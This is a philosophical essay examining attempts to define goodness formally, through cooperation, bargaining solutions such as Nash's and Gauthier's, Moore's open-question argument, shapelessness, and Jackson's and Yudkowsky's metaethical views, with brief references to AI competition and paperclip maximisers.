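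Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, explains how evolution could favour such behaviour. Suppose two foragers share their food and two others don't. One day, one member of each pair finds more than she can use and the other finds nothing. The unlucky non-sharer starves, but the unlucky sharer survives on her partner's surplus. When their luck later reverses, the partner gets some food back. Vallstrom expects the same pressure to act on other societies and on evolving AIs, and holds that nothing is good or bad prior to evolution.

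The best formal evidence for a link between morality and cooperation comes from *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026). In its model, each player has either a good or a bad reputation. A strategy specifies whether to cooperate for each combination of the player's own reputation and the partner's, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies. A norm specifies a player's next reputation, given both players' reputations and actions, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible norms. The paper tests all 1,048,576 combinations of strategy and norm in three kinds of two-player game, including the prisoner's dilemma.

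A cluster of 1,024 combinations stood out as both highly cooperative and hard for other strategies to invade. In all of them, a player with a good reputation cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones. Under the norm, players count as good exactly when they follow the strategy, provided that their partners follow it too. This is close to the definition Aaronson reached by thinking about what "moral" means, although Peña and colleagues were searching for stable societies.

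The most robust combinations add contrition, in which players with a bad reputation cooperate to regain a good one. When two players with bad reputations meet, and the payoffs are the usual ones, a player who defects against a contrite partner gets 5 now but has to accept 0 next time to make amends. A contrite player gets 3 both times, for a total of 6. When errors are very rare, only contrite strategies with a matching norm are stable in every game that Peña and colleagues consider.

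The model assumes that everyone agrees about each person's reputation, but people in real communities often disagree. It also doesn't determine what the word "good" means. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" throughout a combination doesn't change how any player behaves, so Peña and colleagues treat the two versions as the same. We know that "good" is the right name for the players whom others reward only from our understanding of the words.

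Cooperation may not explain all of morality either. Vallstrom mentions disgust, which may have evolved to protect people from disease, as a possible exception. DeScioli and Kurzban (2013), in *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality*, propose that moral condemnation helps bystanders to a dispute all choose the same side, which makes fights less destructive. A rule could serve that purpose just because everyone knew it, even if following it helped nobody. This could account for the strict moral rules some societies have against harmless acts, which are hard to explain if morality consists of ways to help one another.

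Even if cooperation explained every moral belief, that wouldn't settle whether those beliefs were true. Evolution explains why people like sugar, but this doesn't show that eating more of it is good for them. It presumably also explains why people can count, and that doesn't make arithmetic false. Similarly, explaining why people admire loyalty doesn't show whether loyalty is good, bad or neither.

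People also cooperate to do terrible things, so defining goodness as whatever sustains cooperation is a poor way to avoid this question. An army that invades a peaceful neighbour needs loyalty, courage, deference and a fair division of the loot, which are four of Curry's seven. The reading list *Ethics, Game Theory and Biology* recommends a study of how altruism towards one's own group may have evolved together with war, as a warning against assuming that biological altruism is always good.

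We could reply that the invaders should cooperate with their neighbours as well. *Morality as Cooperation Part II* similarly argues that an agent that wants to turn everything into paperclips is evil because no group of agents could cooperate if its members were free to kill each other, not because paperclips are worthless. Which rules a group would accept depends on what each member could get without an agreement, so this reply leads to theories of bargaining. The reply also works only for victims who have something to offer or can fight back. Most people think it is wrong to torture a cow in secret, but doing so needn't disrupt any cooperation, because a cow can't return favours or join an agreement.

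*Eigenism* (2026) avoids part of this problem by giving cooperation a smaller role. It explains much of everyday morality as concern for the well-being of those we are connected to, and reserves morality proper for sustaining cooperation between agents whose interests only partly coincide. This allows for kindness that nobody will return, but a complete definition of goodness would then need an account of well-being as well as a theory of cooperation.

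## Defining goodness as what rational parties would agree on

We could define the good outcome as the one that rational parties would agree on, if we had the right rule for picking that outcome. Game theorists study agreements by analysing bargaining problems. A bargaining problem consists of the outcomes the parties could reach together and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The disagreement point affects what each party has reason to accept. For example, an army that can take whatever it wants has less reason to make peace than one that would lose a war. A solution is a rule that picks one outcome from every bargaining problem.

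This definition would make an old philosophical idea precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, contractarians, following the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, hold that moral rules get their authority from an agreement that self-interested people would have reason to make.

### Nash's solution

The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. It picks the outcome that maximises

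(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the two parties' utilities and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point. Nobody accepts less than they could get without a deal, and lotteries between outcomes are allowed.

Multiplying the gains may look arbitrary, but Nash proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- **Scale.** The choice doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of anyone's utility.
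- **Efficiency.** No available outcome would be better for both parties.
- **Symmetry.** If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain equally.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If the parties would choose an outcome from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that contains it.

The proof uses units in which the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). No available outcome can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that outcome and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above the maximum of 1. So the available outcomes fit inside a symmetrical square with one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If everything in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would pick (1, 1). Removing the unavailable outcomes doesn't change that choice, because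 of the last condition.

In Nash's example, Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Under the rule, Bill hands over everything except the box, and Jack hands over everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If we multiply all of Jack's utilities by 100, his gain becomes 500, but the same trade still has the largest product. A rule that maximized the sum of their utilities would now give Jack all nine goods.

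Harsanyi's theorem did not specify how much weight to give each person, and every method of choosing the weights involved a moral judgement. Nash's rule is attractive largely because it seems to make that choice unnecessary.

### What the rule rewards

Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 dollars to divide, and get nothing if they can't agree. If each one's utility is proportional to money, and Ana's share is x, the product of their utilities is proportional to x(100 − x). This is largest when x is 50, so they split the money equally. The split can be unequal if they would get different amounts without an agreement, or if their attitudes to money differ.

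| Situation | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can secure anything alone | 50 | 50 |
| Ana can secure 40 alone | 70 | 30 |
| Without a deal, Ana will destroy 40 of Ben's savings | 70 | 30 |
| Ana can secure all 100 alone | 100 | 0 |
| Neither can secure anything alone, and Ben's utility is the square root of his share | 67 | 33 |

When Ana can secure 40 alone, the product is (x − 40)(100 − x), which is largest at 70, halfway between 40 and 100. In effect, she takes her 40 and they split the other 60 equally. With the threat, the product is x(140 − x), which is also largest at 70. Under this formula, Ana therefore gains as much from her power to hurt Ben as from bringing something useful to the deal, provided that he believes she would carry out the threat.

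In the last row, Ben is cautious. He would be just as happy with 25 dollars for certain as with an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, because √25 is half of √100. He would rather settle for a small share than risk getting nothing, so he gets less. People are often this cautious because they are poor and need the first few dollars for food. In such cases, the rule gives less money to the person who needs it more.

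These problems come from calling Nash's result "good", not from a mistake in his mathematics. He wanted to know what each party should expect to get when both are rational and equally good at bargaining.

### Gauthier's bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that morality follows from rational self-interest. *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier, 1979) gives the example of factories that release their waste into the air. Each saves money by polluting, whatever the others do, but the pollution costs them more in total than clean disposal would. They have the same reason to cooperate as players in a prisoner's dilemma. But they still need to choose among many possible agreements, since some factories suffer more from the smoke and some would find clean disposal more expensive. They also need a reason to keep the agreement.

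Gauthier measures each party's concession as the fraction of their greatest possible gain that they give up. If Ana could gain at most 100 and settles for 60, she concedes 40%. Gauthier thinks the parties should choose the agreement whose largest concession is smallest. He considers this rational, because nobody has to concede more than is necessary for a deal, and fair, because nobody gains by making someone else accept an unnecessarily small share of their possible gain.

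With two parties, this usually means both concede the same fraction of their highest possible utility. If Ben's utility is the square root of money, Ana gets about 62 dollars and Ben gets 38, which gives each of them 62% of that maximum. Ben does better than under Nash's rule, but his caution still leaves him with less than half the money.

In *Morals by agreement* (1986), Gauthier explains why people should keep agreements by distinguishing two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser breaks an agreement whenever she would gain by it. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements as long as she expects the others to keep them too. With the usual payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, two constrained maximisers who recognise each other get 3 each, while two straightforward maximisers get 1 each. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser, and he uses this argument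 to defend morality as a rational and impartial limit on the pursuit of self-interest.

The argument depends on how well people can tell who will cooperate. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward maximiser, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability q, and if she does, he exploits her. Her average payoff is then 1 + p − q/2, and his is 1 + 2q, so she does better only if p is more than 2.5 times q. On this argument, someone who is very good at faking honesty therefore has no reason to be honest.

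Even if constraint is a good disposition to have, acting on it may not be rational. If a billionaire paid you a fortune to acquire a habit of throwing your hat into every river you crossed, it would make sense to acquire the habit, but it doesn't follow that throwing away your hat makes sense once you have the money. Gauthier's case is even harder to make because most moral rules don't come from actual agreements. He says we should judge our conduct *as if* it came from a bargain. But we would have agreed to many things in situations we were never in, so he has to explain why this imaginary bargain is the one that binds us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reply, that the bargain is a thought experiment for finding out what rationality requires, not a promise.

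In 2013, Gauthier gave up the bargain between maximisers. In his newer version, rational people are cooperators who leave no mutual benefit unused, and they choose the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. A person's proportionate gain is 1 minus their concession, so the formula hardly changes. He mainly changed the meaning of "rational", and a selfish person might not accept the new meaning.

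### The starting point

Gauthier saw that his bargaining rule gives weak protection to people with little power. He imagines a planet with two islands. The Purple People live on one in a prosperous and just society. The Green People live on the other, where they have used up their resources and are close to collapse. Only the Purples can cross the sea, and they could wipe out the Greens without serious risk of retaliation.

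Some Purples want to give up much of their wealth to rescue the Greens. Others want to trade with them, starting from what each side has now, and others would leave them alone. A fourth group points out that without an agreement, the Purples' best option is to kill the Greens and take their island. The Greens would then have nothing at the disagreement point, and no deal could offer the Purples more than the Purples could take by force.

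Gauthier thinks the Purples should either trade or stay away, but he admits that the bargaining rule can't exclude the massacre without a further restriction on the starting point. He borrows one from John Locke by way of Robert Nozick. Under this "Lockean proviso", roughly, people may not improve their own position by making others worse off. The 40 dollars that Ana can secure alone could therefore count in her favour, but not her threat to destroy Ben's savings.

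The proviso makes the results much more attractive, but it is hard to state exactly. "Worse off" has to mean worse than in some other situation, and Gauthier's later theory uses the situation in which the other person is absent. Suppose Ana and Ben land on an island with only enough fruit for one, and Ana, who is stronger, eats it all, so Ben starves. Ana would also have had all the fruit if Ben had been absent, so she hasn't used him to improve her position, and the proviso seems to permit what she did.

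It is also unclear why a selfish person should accept the proviso. According to the later theory, people won't reliably keep an agreement if someone coerced them into their starting position. That gives Ana a reason to respect the proviso if she needs Ben's willing cooperation for a long time. But Ben's refusal to bargain from an unfair starting point is itself a bargaining move, and Ana can likewise refuse any deal that ignores her strength.

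The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general difficulty for contractarians. If they use moral rules to make the starting point fair, those rules don't come from the agreement. But if they allow any starting point, the result may be what John Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage".

### Several reasonable solutions

Even with a fixed starting point, we have to choose a bargaining rule. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique rule. In two-party cases, this is essentially the rule Gauthier later adopted.

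The disagreement is about independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that removing unchosen options makes no difference to the outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben can reach deals with utilities of (75, 75), (100, 0) and (0, 100), or any lottery among them, and both get 0 without a deal. Nash's rule picks (75, 75). Now a new deal worth (100, 70) becomes available. For any utility Ana might get, the most Ben can get is at least as high as before. But Nash's rule switches to the new deal, and Ben drops from 75 to 70. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, better opportunities of this kind never hurt Ben, and here both get about 77. However, their rule does not satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Nash's does.

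Both guarantees sound reasonable, and no rule can provide both along with the other conditions. If the symmetry condition goes too, there are infinitely many solutions. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, explains that the remaining conditions allow any rule that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^a · (u₂ − d₂)^b

where a and b are positive numbers that represent bargaining power. If Ana's power is three times Ben's and their utilities are proportional to money, she gets 75 of the 100 dollars.

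The economist Ken Binmore thinks it is a mistake to look for one correct rule for all bargains. In his view, we first have to specify how people negotiate, then work out what self-interested people would do under that procedure. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) had already derived a solution in two ways, from axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

In Nash's model, Ana and Ben each name a demand at the same time. They get what they ask for if the money covers both demands, and otherwise they get nothing. If they know there are exactly 100 dollars, 90 for Ana and 10 for Ben is stable, since neither can gain by changing only their own demand. So is every other division of the whole sum. But if they are slightly unsure how much money there is, asking for one more dollar adds a risk of ending up with nothing. That added risk is the same for both, but the dollar would increase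 Ben's share by 10% and Ana's by about 1%, so Ben has more reason to ask for it. Their reasons are equally strong only near an even split, which is the division Nash's rule selects.

Another game leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but its players must bid probabilities in an auction and a referee must run a lottery. Binmore finds these rules unnatural and asks who would make the players obey them. His objection is a good reason to prefer Nash's rule for predicting bargains that resemble the demand game, but it doesn't make Nash's outcome fair. Binmore himself says that Nash's solution "has no merit as an ethical concept", because ethical decisions require comparisons between people's utilities. Nash's conditions exclude such comparisons, which made the rule attractive but, for Binmore, also means it can't define goodness.

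Binmore's own theory starts from Rawls's "original position", in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be, and uses Harsanyi's account of utility to describe their choices. He aims to show that purely self-interested people could reach something like Rawls's egalitarian conclusions. If he succeeds, self-interest supports much more equality than the Purples would accept from their actual position. But the theory again requires a common scale for comparing different people's utilities. It also needs a reason for people who know who they are to follow rules they would have chosen in ignorance.

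### Beings with nothing to offer

In the table of bargains, Ben's share falls from 50 to 30 to 0 as Ana becomes better able to manage without him. Infants, many animals and some severely disabled people would be in Ben's final position in a bargain with almost anyone, because they can't offer enough to make a deal worthwhile or do enough damage to pose a threat.

David Hume, whom Gauthier quotes on this problem, held that if we lived among rational creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, we would not be bound by justice in dealing with them. Most people would still think it possible to treat such creatures very badly.

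One defence is that the agreement is only hypothetical. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, points out that an inability to sign contracts therefore doesn't by itself exclude small children or animals. We can imagine an agreement made on a baby's behalf, just as a guardian might make one. But this doesn't answer the objection about power, because even if someone negotiated for a calf, it would have nothing to offer that a farmer couldn't take anyway.

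A better reply is that stronger parties may protect weaker ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who will make an agreement with Jane only if she recognises duties to his dog, Rosko. Parents would presumably demand the same for their children. Healthy people might also support generous care for disabled people in case they become disabled themselves, and many disabled people can contribute far more if others make reasonable accommodations. These replies cover many cases, but not a stray dog that nobody loves, or someone whose disability is already known and whose care will always require more than she can contribute. They also make Rosko's protection depend on Bob's affection, even though the obvious reason not to hurt Rosko is the pain it would cause him.

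Bargaining theory also has no test of whether what powerful people want is good. If Ana enjoys seeing animals suffer and has something valuable to trade, her enjoyment counts in the agreement like any other preference, while the animals' pain counts only if one of the parties objects to it.

### Agreement without contact

The most general proposal does not require the parties to meet. Its agents can never affect one another, perhaps because they live too far apart for light to travel between them, but each knows the others' values and how they reason. The proposal defines the good as the compromise they would all settle on.

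Two people who can never reach each other can still gain from a bargain. Suppose Ana wants there to be music and Ben wants there to be forests, and neither cares where in the universe they are. With a day's work, Ana can produce one piece of music or three forests in her region, and Ben can produce one forest or three pieces of music in his. If both work for themselves, each gets 1. If both work for the other, each gets 3. If only Ana works for herself, she gets 4 and Ben gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each of them can work out what a fair exchange would be, and they can act as if they had agreed to it, provided that each expects the other to do the same.

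Programs that read each other's source code can cooperate similarly, by finding proofs about each other. Whether rational agents would cooperate without any contact depends on the dispute about Newcomb's problem. Under causal decision theory, Ana should make music, because nothing she does can change what Ben does. Under evidential decision theory, she should plant forests if her choice is strong evidence about Ben's, as it may be if he reasons just as she does. Like Oesterheld's formula, this definition gives no answer until someone settles that dispute.

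If the proposal worked, all sufficiently wise agents, however selfish, would pursue the same mixture of everyone's values, which would look a lot like an objective morality. But they would do so only where they had something to gain. If Ana wants as much music as possible and Ben wants as little as possible, and neither cares about anything else, there is no exchange that both prefer. Agents with no interest in what happens elsewhere would also have no reason to take part.

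The proposal must also specify who the parties are. If they include every possible agent, then for each one who wants music there is another who wants silence just as strongly. With equal weights, these preferences cancel out, as do all others, so the compromise ranks all outcomes equally. A simplicity prior wouldn't reliably break the tie, because a goal and its opposite have descriptions of almost the same length.

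If the list includes only agents who exist, we have to know who they are. Nobody on Earth knows what distant civilisations want, or whether there are any. Choosing the weights is a deeper problem. If every agent has the same weight, an agent that makes a billion copies of itself may get a billion times the weight. If the weights depend on resources, an agent that controls a thousand galaxies has far more to offer than one that controls a single planet, so the compromise mostly reflects what the most powerful agents want.

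Binmore's objection to universal bargaining rules is especially serious here, because the agents have no negotiation procedure. If Ana expects Nash's solution and Ben expects Kalai and Smorodinsky's, they may act on different bargains, and they can't talk it over. One may also be committed to doing things the other hates unless the other gives way. We could tell them which rule to use and forbid such threats, but then we would be supplying the fairness the agreement was meant to produce.

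### How far game theory can take us

Definitions drawn from game theory have advantages over a list of human values. They apply in the same way to people, companies, aliens and programs. Once we have the inputs, they give exact answers that anyone can check, as with the 70 dollars and the 30. They can also give selfish people a reason to cooperate, which a statement like "kindness is good" doesn't. A rule for dividing gains without a fight is valuable even if it doesn't define goodness, since wars destroy things that both sides want.

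But these formulas still need the agents and their utility functions as inputs. Bargaining theory also needs the disagreement point, which is what would have happened without an agreement. That is even harder to find in a record of particles, because the record contains only events that took place.

The dependence on power also raises the question of whether good values would survive a long competition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, about a distant future in which AI systems do nearly all the work. He sets aside the difficulty of making those systems pursue their owners' values and asks whether the values themselves could be a handicap.

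Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. In one, competition leaves everyone worse off. For example, several groups might race to colonise space and waste huge amounts of energy, although all would prefer to go more slowly. The obvious solution is a binding agreement, and bargaining theory is the right tool for designing it.

The other problem is that some values may give agents a competitive advantage. Carlsmith thinks this advantage may well survive the "strategy-stealing assumption", which says that a kind agent can copy whatever a ruthless one does and then use the resources for good ends, because the assumption itself may well be false. His main example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy for anything else couldn't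 copy this strategy without defeating her own purpose. She also couldn't negotiate a slower race with the locusts, because they like the race as it is. Agents that stop to reflect, protect frail humans or refuse to lie may have similar disadvantages.

How much this matters depends on facts that nobody knows yet. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that space warfare favours the defender, in which case locusts couldn't take much from anyone else. The commenter estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith says a world of locusts might not be worthless, since they would need great intelligence and might be conscious. He still concludes that the best futures probably require strong limits on competition, although such limits could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

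If we define goodness as what the existing parties would agree on, we can't properly describe this danger. As the locusts spread, their bargaining position improves, and the agreed outcome moves towards what they want. Once nobody else is left, the formula gives its highest score to a universe of burnt-out galaxies. We could prevent this by fixing the list of parties in advance, for example to those alive today. But we would need a reason to choose those parties and that date, and a theory of bargaining can't provide one, because it takes the parties as given.

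## What the difficulty implies about the nature of goodness

Every short formula for goodness so far either gets clear cases wrong or needs somebody to supply the weights, the scale or the starting point. Philosophers drew conclusions from such failures long before anyone wrote these formulas in mathematics. Moore concluded that goodness isn't part of the natural world that scientists study. Others have concluded that good things share no pattern, that goodness is a complicated standard in human minds, or that simple moral theories must be false.

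### Moore's open question

Suppose someone defines "good" as "pleasant". Then "pleasure is good" would mean no more than "pleasure is pleasant". But people who say that pleasure is good mean something that others can dispute. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argues that every definition of "good" fails in this way. Philosophers call his reasoning the open-question argument, and it has four steps:

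1. If "good" meant the same as some description X, "This is X, but is it good?" would be an empty question, like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.
2. For any natural property X, such as being pleasant or being highly evolved, the question isn't empty.
3. So "good" doesn't mean the same as any description of a natural property.
4. So goodness isn't a natural property.

Moore also tries the test on a subtler definition, that a thing is good if we desire to desire it. This sensibly excludes the cigarettes craved by a smoker who wishes she didn't want them. But we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something, and when we do, we aren't wondering whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it.

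As Shackel (2021) explains, Moore argues by elimination. "Good" either names something complex, means nothing, or names something simple. Moore uses the open question against the first option, and rejects the second because everyone understands the question "Is this good?" He concludes that goodness is simple, meaning it has no parts for a definition to list. The complexity-of-value thesis is nearly the opposite, that goodness has far too many parts for a short list. On either view, short definitions will fail, so their failure doesn't favour one over the other.

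The test covers only one definition at a time, and an untested definition might pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) replies that the argument gets more persuasive as more definitions fail, especially if they all seem to fail for the same reason. These failures are reasonable evidence against other short definitions, but much weaker evidence against a definition a thousand pages long, because nobody has tried the test on one.

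Critics of the first step point out that a correct definition needn't be obvious. If correct definitions were always obvious, they could never teach us anything. People had a rough idea of a continuous curve long before nineteenth-century mathematicians defined one, and students still need time to see that the definition is right. Moore's defenders answer that students do see this eventually, and the definition then feels like just an explanation of the word. "Pleasure is good", they say, never feels that way, even to someone who thinks nothing else is good. This reply works well against defining "good" as "pleasant", but it again assumes a definition short enough to think about all at once.

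The question may also stay open for reasons unrelated to a special property. Moore at first defined "what one ought to do" as "what will produce the most good". Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1904 that this definition fails Moore's own test, and Moore soon gave it up. So a question can be open even when both terms are moral. Later philosophers suggested that calling something good commits the speaker to pursuing it where possible, while describing it doesn't. If they are right, the question will stay open for every description, whether or not goodness is a natural property.

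### Water and H₂O

According to a very influential objection from the 1970s, goodness may be a natural property even though "good" differs in meaning from every natural description. "Water" and "H₂O" also differ in meaning, since someone can talk about water all her life without having heard of hydrogen, yet experiments showed that water is H₂O. Synthetic naturalism is the view that goodness is likewise a natural property, though thinking about the word "good" will never reveal which one. The definition of temperature supports the objection. A cook can know what "hot" means without having heard of entropy, and thinking about the word would never lead her to the physicists' definition.

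Synthetic naturalists who say that a definition of goodness exists haven't yet shown what it is or that it is short. Chemists had samples of water and a description of what they were looking for: whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers. H₂O fits that description. Anyone who hopes to discover what goodness is has to write a similar description first, and choosing one is a moral choice. Suppose the description is "whatever makes acts contribute to a stable society". Research might then show that the property is a tendency to make people happy, but it might just as well turn out to be obedience to the authorities.

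The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that to be good is just to be good, not to be whatever plays a certain role. Water is different because to be water is to be whatever explains certain facts, and chemistry can discover what that is.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons make a related objection by comparing "good" with "water". If the lakes on a distant planet contained some other liquid, its people could call it "water" without disagreeing with us. Now suppose that the job description for "good" picks out total happiness on Earth and respect for rights on the other planet. When travellers from the two planets argue about whether to kill one person to save five, they seem to disagree, but if "good" worked like "water", they would only be using one word for two things.

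Even if Moore was right, a formula might still identify every good thing. He allowed that whatever we desire to desire may always be good, but denied that this is what "good" means. Someone could likewise hold that goodness is a non-natural property and that all and only the things that increase happiness have it. A formula for happiness would then correctly identify every good thing without stating what goodness is. That would be enough to judge a world from a record of its particles.

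### Whether good things share a pattern

A formal definition of goodness has to state what good things have in common without using moral words. According to the shapelessness thesis, which philosophers usually credit to John McDowell, this is impossible. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen defines the thesis as the claim that the things an evaluative word applies to have no real similarity that can be described in independent, non-evaluative terms.

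Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but it is hard to say what else they have in common. Causing pain isn't enough to make an act cruel, since a doctor who puts a needle into a patient's spine also causes pain. New details can also keep reversing a judgement. Refusing chocolate to a child who badly wants it may be unkind. It may be kind if her teeth are at risk, and unkind again if someone has just hurt her feelings and she needs comfort.

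Nearly everyone agrees that two situations can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. This guarantees a definition of a sort, a table that lists every possible situation with the correct verdict beside it. But even for a toy world of 300 cells, each on or off, the table would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. McDowell argues that the situations marked "cruel" might have nothing else in common, in which case no definition shorter than the table would work.

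Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against this in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They observe that our moral judgements respond to ordinary facts. We may think it was wrong to break a promise, decide it was right when we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change our minds again when we learn that many more people died as a result. People also learn moral words from a limited number of examples and can then apply them to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think this would be incredible if the examples had no pattern, so there must be one that learners pick up, though it may be very complicated and may have the form "either this or that or the other".

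*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) collects several replies. If the pattern is complicated, somebody should explain how children learn it, and if it is simple, it is puzzling that nobody has written it down. Psychologists have found that people identify robins as birds faster than penguins, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical examples rather than look for a feature all birds share. People also reason with rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly", and they consistently apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures and chemical compositions.

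These are good replies to the claim that all good things must share a feature, but a formal definition doesn't require a shared feature. "Jadeite or nephrite" is an exact definition of jade. "Close enough to a typical robin" becomes a formula once someone chooses a measure of closeness and a cut-off. Programmers also routinely write rules with exceptions.

McDowell instead thinks that people can apply a concept to new cases because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what resembles what. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man in colourful clothes who dances for his even older parents. Chinese onlookers see filial piety, while a foreigner might watch him many times without understanding why. If McDowell is right, the pattern depends partly on the onlookers, and a definition would have to describe them as well as the dance, which would make it far longer but not necessarily impossible.

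The argument from learning can show that there is a pattern in what people *call* good, but not that the pattern matches what is good. People who learned the word from slave owners also picked up a pattern, and Väyrynen stresses that competent speakers can be wrong about which things a word correctly applies to. He also finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. The strongest conclusion he has seen its supporters defend is that shapelessness may be true for all anyone knows.

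### Defining moral words together

Jackson has also proposed a way to define moral words without using any moral words. First, we write down everything that people would accept about morality after thinking it through. The list would include statements about which acts are wrong, how wrongness relates to blame, and how believing that an act is right usually affects what people do. Then we replace each moral word with a variable. If M is the whole list, the definition reads:

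There is exactly one set of properties x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for which M(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) is true, and rightness is x₁.

The list explains "wrong" partly by "blame" and "blame" partly by "wrong", but this need not be circular, because we can define several unknowns together if we have enough information about them. Suppose x is twice y, y is one more than z, and all three add up to 11. No single equation determines any of the numbers, but together they imply that x is 6, y is 3 and z is 2. Aaronson's scores for moral players are defined in the same way.

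If Jackson's proposal succeeds, the definition follows from what moral words mean but is too long for anyone to find obvious. He can therefore explain why Moore's question feels open without comparing goodness to water.

The list needs many links to non-moral facts, because a claim like "good is the opposite of bad" stays true if we swap the two words, as does everything in the reputation model of Peña and colleagues. The phrase "after thinking it through" also raises the problem of idealised preferences again, because someone has to say what counts as thinking well. And if two communities would end up with different lists, their word "right" might refer to two different properties. Jackson's method shows how a definition could be given in non-moral terms, but that definition would be about as long as a full statement of morality.

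### A standard in human minds

Yudkowsky also thinks that "right" stands for something too long to write down, namely a standard that human brains apply. *The Meaning of Right* illustrates this with a brain that automatically labels every group of objects with the remainder after division by five. Its owner would see "two-ness" in a group of 17, and might mistake this for an extra physical property of the group. But the remainder is still 2, and would be even if an injury made him see a 3.

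In the same way, Yudkowsky says, "right" refers to a huge set of questions about a situation, such as whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives. The set also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if she heard them, but not the question "What do I want?" So if someone gave Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because the pill wouldn't change what he means by "right" now, which includes whether people survive.

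This gives Yudkowsky an answer to Moore. Whether things that meet this standard are really right feels like an open question because nobody can see the standard written out. If we could write out both halves of the question in full, it would have the form "Is A the same as A?" Yudkowsky is in effect saying that the correct analysis of "good" is not obvious, and explaining why.

The failure of short definitions is some evidence for one half of this theory, that the standard is long. It doesn't support the other half, that the standard has a human source, because a long standard could exist independently of human minds. For that, Yudkowsky relies on evolution, which he thinks explains where moral judgement came from and leaves no reasonable doubt that its source is human. But a follower of Moore could accept this evolutionary account in full and still hold that moral truths, like those of arithmetic,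 don't depend on human minds.

People have called the theory both realist and relativist. Yudkowsky (2008) restates it in *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*, and in the comments he calls it "real and objective, just not universal". It is realist because the claim that killing is wrong is true whatever anyone believes or wants. But the standard that "wrong" refers to depends on the speaker's mind. A creature that cared only about making paperclips might have a word that guided its choices just as "right" guides ours. Its claims using that word could also be true, and perhaps no argument would ever persuade it to care about people.

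One commenter on the essay objects that this makes moral disagreement impossible. If Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't, Bob is talking about his standard and Sally about hers, so they could both be correct. Moore made much the same objection in 1912 to the theory that people who call something good are only reporting their own approval.

Yudkowsky answers that people don't know everything their own standards imply. When Bob and Sally argue about abortion, each is estimating what they would conclude if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. If their standards imply the same verdict, one of them is mistaken. He expects human standards to overlap a great deal because human brains are so similar. For example, if three people find a pie, all three will probably think of giving each person a third.

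If Bob's and Sally's standards give different verdicts, though, Yudkowsky has to say that they only seem to disagree. *Is this a fair summary?* raises the worry that human intuitions differ so widely that "we" has no common standard to refer to. Bob and Sally could still clash without contradicting each other, because, as the philosopher Charles Stevenson held, moral statements express attitudes, and two attitudes can conflict even if neither is true or false. Yudkowsky could say this about Bob and Sally, and about the travellers from the two planets, but he would then concede to the relativist that some moral arguments are contests between people who want different things. How many are like this depends on how similar human standards are, which nobody has measured.

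### Simplicity as evidence

Failure to find a simple definition of goodness wouldn't directly show that simple moral theories are false, because a theory can be simple in one vocabulary and complicated in another. Hedonism can be stated in four words, "Only pleasure is good", even if describing pleasure in terms of particles would take a million pages. A hedonist could accept that length as a discovery about pleasure. Counterexamples, such as the plan to fill the universe with brains set to maximum happiness, are a more serious threat to her view.

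She might reply that simplicity is evidence for her theory, as it is in physics. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten measurements, but it fits their errors as well as the law behind them, so it usually predicts the eleventh badly. Moral judgements contain errors too. Many people once thought slavery acceptable, and a theory with a clause for each of their judgements would have had a clause permitting it.

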